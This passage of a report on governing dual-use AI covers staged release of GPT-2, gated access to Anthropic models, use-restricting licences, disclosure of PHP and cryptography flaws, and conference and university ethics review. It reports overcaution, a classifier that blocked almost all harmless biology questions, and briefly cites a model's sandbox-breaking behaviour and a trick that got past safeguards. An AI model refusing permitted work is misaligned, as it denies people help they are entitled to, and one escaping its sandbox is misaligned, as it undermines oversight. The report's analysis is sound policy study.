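In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media, so it released only the smallest of four versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the next nine months in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The last column of the table below shows how credible people found each version's writing, on average, in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

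| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored online forums, including some known for spreading disinformation. It found people discussing ways to misuse the model, but these discussions had declined by May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to media coverage. When OpenAI released the largest version, it reported “no strong evidence of misuse so far”.

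That does not show that the delay prevented misuse. The largest version had not been public, so nobody could have misused it, and the smaller ones may have been too weak. Solaiman and colleagues say it was still hard to get a language model to write convincing messages consistently without human supervision. Forums also provide little evidence about governments and organised criminals, and several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The fears were premature but not wrong, since fraudsters and propagandists now use much better models.

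OpenAI's delay in releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 gave researchers time to study the potential for misuse. OpenAI shared these versions with four research organisations under legal agreements. One of them, the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that classified about 95% of passages correctly when half of them came from GPT-2.

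OpenAI warned that the detector was not accurate enough to be used alone. Suppose it is right 95% of the time for both human and machine-written text, and 1% of the comments on a website are machine-written. Among 10,000 comments, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about one in six flagged comments would be machine-written.

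OpenAI cited the small rise in credibility between August and November, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the largest version. This is a risky way to decide because steps that each look small can add up. The two steps from May to November raised credibility by a total of 0.84 points. A developer judging whether a model is safe should also compare it with what was public before the first release.

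*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-2 back as largely negative, with complaints that OpenAI wanted publicity. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that the decision was futile. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also rebuilt GPT-2 but decided not to publish it, to support the new norm of holding such models back. These student projects suggest that a determined government could also have rebuilt the model.

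OpenAI alone decided when to release each version and who could see it early, and its negotiations with partners were long. Researchers without an agreement had to wait or use a copy. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would deny them access next time.

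A staged release also fails if the model leaks. In 2022, Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on the company's computers. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). That left little time to study the model's social effects, since useful research of this kind generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

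### Gated access: Claude and a set of toxic proteins

In 2026, developers usually restrict a powerful commercial model by keeping it on their own computers and giving some users more freedom than others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

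The safeguards rely on classifiers, small AI systems that look for risky requests. With Fable 5, the first version, flagged requests went to an older, less capable model. Anthropic's general models block most cybersecurity work because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person wants to repair it or exploit it. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

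This system blocks people who have good reasons but no approval, and at first it blocked many others. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Fable 5 initially blocked almost all questions about biology, including harmless ones about symptoms and laboratory results. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its classifier and cut these blocks by about 85%. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

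Anthropic had kept biology tightly restricted because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon "significant uplift". Biology requests are also hard to sort into safe and dangerous ones, because developers of a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to stop.

A government can also restrict a model after its developer has released it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days the US government ordered restrictions, citing national security. The order effectively barred access for anyone who was not a US national (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). To comply, Anthropic suspended access for all customers (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

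*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its own model. The models had returned by 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked the trick that had prompted the order “in over 99% of cases”, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only that trick, and attackers can look for others.

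There is some evidence that restricting access helps defenders. Happe and colleagues cite Anthropic's claim that an earlier restricted model, Mythos Preview, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The people who maintain such software got the model first, so they could start on repairs before everyone had a similar tool. It is not known how many attacks the restrictions have prevented. Happe and colleagues also mention research in which small models running on a user's own computer achieved competitive results in breaking into systems, so defenders' head start may not last long.

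Crootof's pretext problem applies here too, because restricting access also keeps a valuable model under Anthropic's control. The company charges the same for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so it is not using the restriction to charge more for the less restricted version. But it hasn't released the weights of either model, and safety is unlikely to be the only reason.

Access restrictions can also protect data. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft researchers and their partners used AI to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins on a computer, producing more than 70,000 variants. The software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders missed many of these variants. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

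Anyone can read the paper, but access to the sensitive data and code is restricted in tiers according to how dangerous they are. Researchers apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, and state who they are and what they plan to do. The non-profit is separate from Microsoft, so the researchers who would benefit from exclusive access to the data do not decide who else gets them. An independent scientist without a well-known employer may still find it harder to get approval. The 97% figure supports sharing the problem with the screening companies, but it does not show that keeping the data from others prevented any harm.

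### Licences that forbid named uses

A developer who releases a model's weights can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, such as harassment or automated decisions about people's legal rights. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff et al., 2024) estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had such a licence by the end of 2023. The models included Stable Diffusion and Meta's Llama 2.

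That count shows how often people chose or inherited a licence, but not whether they obeyed it. Stable Diffusion's licence requires anyone who shares an adapted version to pass on the restrictions, so one popular model can account for many repositories.

The available evidence suggests that compliance with licences is poor. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M banned commercial use, but most of the repositories that Peng and colleagues found with models trained on the dataset allowed it. That ban should have been easier to enforce than a ban on a particular harm, because the repositories were public and stated their licences openly. Someone who uses a model to harass a neighbour leaves the licensor far less evidence.

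Even a large company may be unable to do much about a known violation of its licence. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's terms forbade military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take back the researchers' copy. A few days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. The licensor decides which uses to forbid and can make exceptions.

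A licence that forbids certain uses mostly restrains people who respect it, including companies with lawyers. A fraudster who already risks prison has little reason to worry about breach of contract. The licence may still help by giving a hosting site clear grounds to remove a tool, or by making a respectable firm reconsider. Some developers have stopped using such licences. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under terms that listed forbidden uses, but released its R1 model a month later under the MIT licence, which forbids none.

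### Coordinated disclosure: the PHP flaws

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to write a patch, which they release together with a public warning. Some security researchers have long preferred full disclosure, which means publishing the flaw at once to force the maintainers to act. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2018 that AI researchers could also limit disclosure by sharing some work on attacks only among trusted organisations.

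PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers who had audited it with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and PHP's maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October 2026. News of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the patches, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

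An attacker's speed matters because sites do not all install a patch at once. Suppose a million sites are vulnerable and half of those still unpatched install the patch each day. An attacker who needs a week to work out an attack will find about 7,800 sites still open, while one who uses AI to do it in a day will find 500,000. A leak makes this worse by letting attackers start before anyone has a patch to install.

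By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). That is encouraging, but five days is a short time, and careful attackers may have gone unnoticed. It is also hard to tell how much the private warning helped, since some sites had protected themselves by limiting access after the leak.

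The people who find a flaw and those who maintain the software decide when to disclose it, and website owners have to trust them. Until a patch is released, owners who do not know about the flaw cannot take even a simple precaution, such as switching off a feature. Keeping them uninformed is reasonable when a patch takes days or weeks, but harder to justify when it takes years.

### Withholding: the cryptography findings of December 2026

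On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods.

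The statement does include the remedy, urging everyone to switch to the new post-quantum standards. It says the weaknesses do not affect these standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to finish their own switch several years from now but will instead do so in the first half of 2027.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this case lies between the program flaw and the fake voice. A good remedy exists, but it spreads slowly because organisations have to replace cryptography throughout their systems. Publishing the method now would help attackers at once and most defenders only later. Defenders can also switch without knowing how the attack works. These are strong reasons for withholding the details, stronger than OpenAI's for holding back GPT-2.

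The reasons for withholding weaken with time, because others may find the same weaknesses. Two companies did so separately within months, and their statement warns that “American labs are not the only research labs”. Attackers who find the weaknesses will not announce it. If the weaknesses affect encryption, attackers could record messages today and read them later, and switching to different encryption afterwards would not protect those messages.

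The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that two companies and the officials they consult now privately hold the knowledge of which systems are at risk. Almost everyone else has to act without it. The brief also notes that the official warnings differed. Three US agencies jointly said on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, warned in a separate notice of “a significant threat” to systems that protect sensitive information. Someone who runs a hospital network cannot tell from these warnings how urgently to spend money on switching to new encryption.

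Independent cryptographers can't apply Crootof's laugh test either, because the companies have given them nothing to examine. Some outside confirmation comes from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed. The agency said the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies also decided to bring forward their own expensive switch, which suggests that they believe what they say.

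It is far too early to know whether withholding the findings has prevented any attacks. Unlike normal coordinated disclosure, the arrangement also has no agreed point at which the public learns the details. The companies could set one without revealing the method, for example by promising to let outside cryptographers examine the findings once the most important systems have switched.

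## Does ethics review at AI conferences change research?

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with the US government on what to publish about the cryptographic weaknesses. Most AI research instead reaches readers through conferences, where reviewers could ask about misuse before publication. When EMNLP accepted the paper on the news-comment generator in 2019, it had no rule on the consequences of research. The main AI conferences now have such rules, and researchers have begun to measure their effects.

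### From impact statements to checklists

*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2018) compared computer scientists to doctors who write about a treatment's benefits and ignore its side effects. It proposed that peer reviewers insist that every paper discuss its reasonable negative impacts as well as its positive ones, with evidence for both. To decide what is reasonable, it suggested starting with harms that the press had covered widely. By that test, the voice-cloning group would have to write about fraud. But the test would probably have missed the use of drug-design software to propose toxic molecules, which even the software's owners had long overlooked.

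Hecht and colleagues would still have conferences publish a paper likely to do more harm than good, but they wanted universities to count a record of such papers against people applying for jobs or promotion. They were stricter about grants, because they thought taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. They also predicted that some authors would paste the same stock paragraph into every paper, and thought even this would be better than silence.

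In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to write an impact statement on the possible social consequences of their work, which did not count towards the page limit. Reviewers could also flag a paper to have it examined for ethical problems. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the rules on rejection were confusing. NeurIPS warned in its call for papers that it might reject a submission on ethical grounds, but promised in its FAQ not to reject one solely because of the impact statement. The two rules are compatible if the conference judges the work itself rather than how frankly the authors describe its dangers. In that first year, the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with good technical reviews to ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions.

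A year later, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that covered, among other things, whether authors had discussed any negative effects on society. Such a discussion now took up space in the paper itself, although everyone got an extra page. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) introduced advice for authors and reviewers to go with the checklist. Other conferences followed. According to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and strongly encouraged authors to discuss consequences.

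Under the current NeurIPS Code of Ethics, the conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors should tell readers if their method could help with fraud, harassment or the impersonation of public figures, and should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. They should also stop using withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticise them, which would seem to rule out training new models on DukeMTMC. NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if its checklist is missing.

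ICLR's review form has a box for ethics flags. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a research ethics policy, and its *Peer-review Ethics* sets out separate rules against cheating in the review process. ACL's conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which uses ethics reviewers. One sample review in its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* criticises researchers who lied to a website's moderators to get access to private posts, then released the posts with the usernames still attached.

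Like much of ethics review, that example concerns how researchers treated people during a study. In 2021, NAACL, the North American conference in the ACL family, accepted seven papers on condition that the authors answered questions or met other requirements. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, most of these authors had to clarify how they had handled research on human subjects. A paper can easily pass such a check even if it would be very useful to someone committing fraud.

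### A flagged paper at NeurIPS

Suppose the voice-cloning group had submitted its paper to NeurIPS in 2026. The reviewers' calendar ran from 29 May to 25 June (NeurIPS, 2026). Suppose also that, during those weeks, one reviewer noticed that the group planned to release the trained model, worried that it could be used for fraud and flagged the paper.

NeurIPS (2026) recruited volunteers to review up to five flagged papers each, mainly between 6 and 20 July. A volunteer compares the voice-cloning paper with the Code of Ethics and recommends, for example, that the authors give the model only to speech clinics. The authors can read this review but do not learn who wrote it, and the conference does not make the flag public. The programme committee, which runs the ordinary review, treats the ethics review as advice when it makes the decision. It rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases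 of gross violation, and in the past it has invited those authors to revise and try again.

The process depends heavily on the ordinary reviewers. If none of them thinks of fraud, the ethics reviewers will probably never see the paper.

It is also unclear whether anyone would check that the authors restricted the model. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2021 the NeurIPS committee seldom made acceptance conditional on following the ethics reviewers' advice, and that it checked compliance only in those cases. About 265 papers received an ethics review that year. NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026).

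### What authors wrote about misuse

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of authors effectively declined to write one, often by writing "not applicable", which NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work. By contrast, OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 had a 4,337-word statement that discussed misuse in detail.

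The word "malicious" occurs 113 times in the collection, so at most 6% of the statements contain it. "Privacy" occurs 403 times. These counts are only a rough guide, because authors can describe misuse in other words. Statements in computer vision averaged 166 words, compared with 223 in language research, even with the GPT-3 paper excluded. One might have expected the computer-vision statements to be longer, since surveillance patents often cite papers in that field.

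Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements, chosen at random. Of these, 19% mentioned privacy and 6% mentioned effects on the media, mostly misinformation. Some of these authors were describing a benefit, such as better detection of fake news. Others praised their work at length and added a short warning at the end. One team, for instance, conceded that any method of its kind could have military uses and that “Our work is no exception.” Another argued that its work was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology because it only improved an existing capability. Only 24% of the statements indicated who should deal with a problem, such as researchers, companies, policymakers or the people who put systems into use.

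When the statements became voluntary in 2021, most authors stopped writing them. Liu and colleagues found a discussion of social impact in 768 accepted papers, or 33%, whereas 90% had attempted one the year before. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact" and could have missed discussions worded differently, but they read a dozen of the papers without a match and found none. Requiring a statement evidently got more authors to write something than a checklist question did.

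Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the 2021 discussions. Authors mentioned malicious users in 14% of them, which works out at roughly one in twenty accepted papers. They tended to repeat a few examples, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. Authors proposed a way to reduce some harm, not necessarily misuse, in 11% of the discussions, and had put one into practice in 2%.

Liu and colleagues think that authors who point to malicious users often see the harm as beyond their control. That view may be fair for a general mathematical method, but it is less convincing for a trained model, because its authors decide whether to release it.

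In a small survey that both Ashurst and Nanayakkara cite, most researchers had spent less than two hours on their 2020 statement. Still, some supporters of the requirement valued the thinking it made them do. Most authors probably wrote their statements when their research was nearly finished, so the statements are weak evidence of whether that thinking affected their next project.

### A checklist for dual use

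Kaffee and colleagues wanted authors to answer more specific questions. In 2023 they found that existing AI ethics checklists did not cover dual use, so they wrote eight questions for conferences to add. The table gives answers the voice-cloning group might honestly write.

| Question for authors | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Did you state the intended use? | Yes, speech for patients |
| Could companies or governments use the work for surveillance? | Perhaps, after adapting it to recognise voices |
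| Could it have military uses? | Yes, such as faking an officer's orders |
| Could someone use it to harm or oppress people, especially marginalised groups? | Yes, by faking a recording of an activist |
| Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example with disinformation? | Yes |
| Did you use your institution's or other resources to limit misuse? | No |
| Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse? | No |
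| Did your institution's ethics board review the work for dual use and approve it? | No, it checked only the patients' consent |

These questions would make the group consider several dangers it might otherwise have ignored. But none is specifically about fraud, the most likely misuse, so the group could complete the list without thinking of phone scams that target elderly people. Kaffee and colleagues left out crime because they considered it too broad and thought the other questions could cover it.

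Researchers who present almost any general language model would also have to answer yes to the questions about surveillance, military use, oppression and manipulation, so the answers alone don't help a reviewer distinguish a risky model from an ordinary one. The last three questions are about support from institutions, and none is about whether authors should withhold anything.

Kaffee and colleagues based the list on their survey of language researchers, not on a trial with authors. One respondent did not welcome the subject and wrote, “Please don't ruin science.” Kaffee and colleagues present the list as a starting point for discussion that researchers can use when choosing a project and before publishing it.

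### What happened to 446 flagged papers

In *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, Srikumar and colleagues (2022) called for more research on the new forms of ethics review. The most direct test so far is a September 2026 study by Nishi and colleagues. ICLR publishes all submissions and their reviews, even for rejected papers, so outsiders can see which papers a reviewer flagged and look for later versions.

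Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found ethics flags on 2,498 of them. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026. ICLR also received far more papers by then, which may explain part of the increase.

Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a public catalogue for later versions and ranked the results by how closely the titles, authors and abstracts matched. They then read the best 601 matches and kept 446 that were clearly the same project. For each one, they found the part of the paper the reviewer had objected to and checked what the authors had done about it.

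| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as the data, model or tests | 5 | 1% |

Authors had changed their methods or procedures in 76 papers (17%). Some had removed details that identified people, asked an ethics board for approval, added safety tests or changed how they released their data. New wording can make a paper more honest, but it does little to stop someone who wants to misuse the method.

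The researchers also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version, which other people would judge. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern.

Another panel could easily miss the same problem. If each reviewer has a one in four chance of flagging it, a new panel of four will miss it about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Reviewers also often disagree about which papers to accept. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same papers and disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them.

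Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to be interviewed, but only three agreed. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but hardly touched the methods, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". Another cut the part that reviewers had criticised and recruited 5,000 people for a further round of annotation, yet thought the main criticism had been about presentation. Three people can't represent the field, but the second interview shows that authors may make large changes without accepting an ethical argument.

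The 17% could underestimate the flags' effect, because the study could not count projects that authors abandoned after a flag. It found no later version of 1,411 papers. If authors had dropped 10% of these because of the flag, that would add 141 cases to the 76, and flags would have had a substantial effect in 37% of the known cases. The search also looked for similar titles and abstracts, so it was more likely to miss projects that had changed direction.

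A flagged paper may go unchanged for good reason. The reviewer may have been mistaken, or the authors may already have had the safeguard in place, as they did in six of the 25 histories. Authors also often improve a paper between submissions anyway, so without a comparison group of unflagged papers, we can't tell how many of the 76 changes the flags caused.

The study leaves the effect of misuse flags less clear, because the flags also covered discrimination, privacy and the treatment of research participants, and the results are not broken down by type of concern. All the papers came from ICLR, and they included no flagged papers that ICLR had accepted, on which reviewers may have had more influence. Still, almost half of the papers that the authors tried to publish again had no relevant change, which would be surprising if flags regularly redirected research.

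### Security and privacy conferences

Computer-security researchers attack systems as part of their work, so they had to face some of these questions earlier. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system without its maintainers' consent. A leading security conference accepted their paper for 2021, which caused a public row.

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) analyses 99 calls for papers from the four top security conferences and draws on interviews with 20 researchers, half senior and half junior. The USENIX Security Symposium first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, and by 2017 all four conferences had done so. Three of them now have a research ethics committee. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members examine it and question the authors through the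 submission website. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide.

In 2025, USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in every paper. It rejected more than 20% of the submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. One programme chair told the interviewers that “almost anyone I've talked to hates it”. Two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section, much as Hecht and colleagues had predicted. But another interviewee had considered ethics more carefully for USENIX than for any other conference, and uses that reflection as a starting point for new papers.

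The interviewees knew most about coordinated disclosure. A security reviewer can ask authors who have not told the maintainers about a flaw to do so before publication. AI reviewers seldom have such a clear remedy.

Hantke and colleagues recorded opinions but did not compare research before and after a rule changed. People who care about ethics were probably more willing to be interviewed. The study therefore explains well why researchers resent or value the rules, but it can't show that the rules prevented harm.

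### Could conferences do better?

By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. Nishi and colleagues suggest requiring a short ethics plan at an early stage, before authors can submit the full paper. This would help most with consent and data collection, where the damage may be irreversible by the time of review. A late review can still help prevent misuse by influencing whether authors release a finished model, unless they have already posted it online.

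Early review would also take a lot of work. Several junior interviewees in the security study wanted advice from an ethics committee before they began a project, but at least four senior ones thought there were too few people to provide it. One such service had already closed because hardly anyone used it. Researchers who don't notice an ethical problem have no reason to ask for advice, so a compulsory plan would probably reach more of them, but it would also create paperwork for many harmless projects. Universities could share this work by reviewing projects before they start.

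Hantke and colleagues want to keep ethics sections compulsory but make them less of a formality. Authors would answer four short questions about who is affected, what the impacts are, how to reduce them and why they decided to proceed. Those could then certify that they have nothing to discuss and skip the full section, if that is the case. This seems better than forcing a theorist to invent a risk, though a careless author could also claim the exemption.

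Better-qualified reviewers might make criticism harder to dismiss. USENIX Security paired philosophers with technical reviewers on its ethics committee in 2025, and two interviewees spoke well of it. Interviewees rated the general idea of adding outside experts 4.6 out of 5, but the researchers had told them to ignore practical difficulties. For the voice-cloning paper, a fraud investigator would probably be more useful than a philosopher. Experts can't help with a paper that nobody flags, so one interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of unflagged papers.

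Authors can publish rejected work elsewhere or post it online. Two security researchers were not very worried about this, because papers outside the top conferences do little for a career and have “basically no impact”. That is a reasonable argument about discouraging researchers from doing such work, but a swindler can use a method wherever it was published. Hecht and colleagues wanted journalists to ask about the downsides of research posted online without review, which might at least warn the public.

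Nishi and colleagues mainly recommend that ethics flags stay with a paper when it is resubmitted. Authors would tell the new conference in confidence that someone had flagged the work, what kind of concern it was, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then make a new judgment about the concern, while the ordinary reviewers would not learn about the earlier rejection. This addresses a real weakness, as one interviewee in the security study had seen a top conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

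Without the independent judgement, a single mistaken reviewer could burden a paper for years. The scheme relies on authors to report their own flags, although organisers could check this for ICLR papers, whose reviews are public. Nishi and colleagues have not tested the scheme, and it would work only if all the major conferences took part. Even then, authors could avoid it by posting the paper and the model online instead of resubmitting.

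## What can universities, funders and governments take on?

Unlike conference reviewers, a university or a funder can act before the work begins, and a government can set rules for companies that never submit a paper.

### Why research ethics boards miss misuse

In the United States, university institutional review boards can already stop a study. They apply a federal regulation called the Common Rule to research on people. A board asks whether the risks to participants are reasonable, given the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board “should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research”.

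Under this limit, a board reviewing the voice-cloning study could consider the method's value to future patients but not the frauds. The limit does have a purpose, because if boards could weigh effects on public policy, members could block a study whose likely conclusions they disliked.

SACHRP, the committee that advises the department on these rules, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that boards also protect some people outside a study, such as relatives who could catch an infection from a volunteer in a vaccine trial. But the harm has to follow directly from the research. For example, a board reviewing a study of aggression in the brothers of young offenders should consider whether it could stigmatise their families, but not whether the authorities might later use the results to justify watching such families. SACHRP recognises that a harm can be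 very likely and still too indirect to count. Voice fraud is such a harm, because it is easy to foresee but happens only after other people have packaged and used the model.

Many AI projects never reach an ethics review board. Boards often decide that a study isn't research on people if its subject is an algorithm rather than human behaviour.

However, the Common Rule doesn't stop universities from doing more. Their officials may review a project again after the board has approved it, and may reject it.

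### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University set up a separate review in 2020. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how they ran it with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gives grants to Stanford researchers. They chose grants because researchers who never need a board's approval still need money. The process has five steps:

1. Applicants attach a statement to their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then name principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them.
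2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and forwards the ones it would like to fund.
3. At least two professors read each of these, one from a related field and one from a different one. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see the comments but not the ratings.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must respond.
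5. Those applicants discuss safeguards with the panel's chairs, by email or in person. When the process is complete, the panel makes its recommendation and the institute releases the money. The panel can recommend against a grant as a last resort, but the institute has the final say.

At first, many applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require the principles and design choices in step 1.

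In its first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. All said they would take part again, although some only if they had to.

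Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggest a more modest effect. Four could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were large. One engineering team, for instance, made privacy its main research question. Six were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five reported no change, and one had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

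Bernstein and colleagues did not know what the researchers would have done without the review, and a few of them had applied for the grant because of it. The organisers also evaluated their own scheme, though outsiders conducted the interviews. Even so, four concrete changes among 16 people is encouraging for a process that mostly required one page of writing.

The evidence on misuse is weaker. Applicants raised dual use in 10 of the 35 statements, and panellists raised it in their comments on eight projects. One team wanted to build models that analyse satellite images for sustainability research, and admitted that authoritarian states could use the models for surveillance. It argued that such states already had the resources to collect their own data, and promised to build models only for sustainability. The panellists commented that naming a possible misuse does not by itself prevent it,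 and that the team was only assuming malicious users would prefer other data. They still let the project pass without asking the team to respond.

Another team was developing sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use against staff. After several exchanges, the team promised to explain in every paper why its privacy features matter. That could influence other researchers, but an employer who wants to spy on staff can leave the features out.

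By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals for AI research worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) and the review's organisers. It had found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the institute's projects. In the first year the share was at most 51% (18 of 35), even if applicants and panellists never raised dual use about the same project. The projects may have become riskier, but by 2024 applicants also had a better template, which included examples of risks.

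In one case, those examples helped researchers notice that their program for predicting chemical toxicity could also be used to find poisons. The drug-design company had missed the same danger until a weapons conference asked about it. The researchers promised to publicise the program's intended uses and monitor how it was used. The panel wanted more, so they consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. Stanford's reviewers then began writing their own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is a better result than a paragraph about misuse in a finished paper, although nobody can tell whether it prevented any poisonings.

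The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists the one-page statement among the required documents. The Stanford Daily reports that the panel had also received requests from researchers outside the grant process and that the organisers had begun expanding into other areas of engineering and technology.

### Could a national funder do the same?

David Magnus, one of the founders, named scale as the biggest challenge in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*. With two readers per proposal, going from 40 proposals to 4,000 would raise the number of readings from 80 to 8,000, mostly done by professors with other work to do.

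A large funder can reduce that number by sorting proposals first. The European Union did this in Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that every applicant filled in an ethics checklist, which included questions about misuse. In one part of the programme, staff then picked out the proposals in line for funding that needed a closer look. Two or more outside experts screened these, and only serious or complicated cases went on to a full assessment. As at conferences, a project can pass quickly if neither the applicants nor the staff think of the danger.

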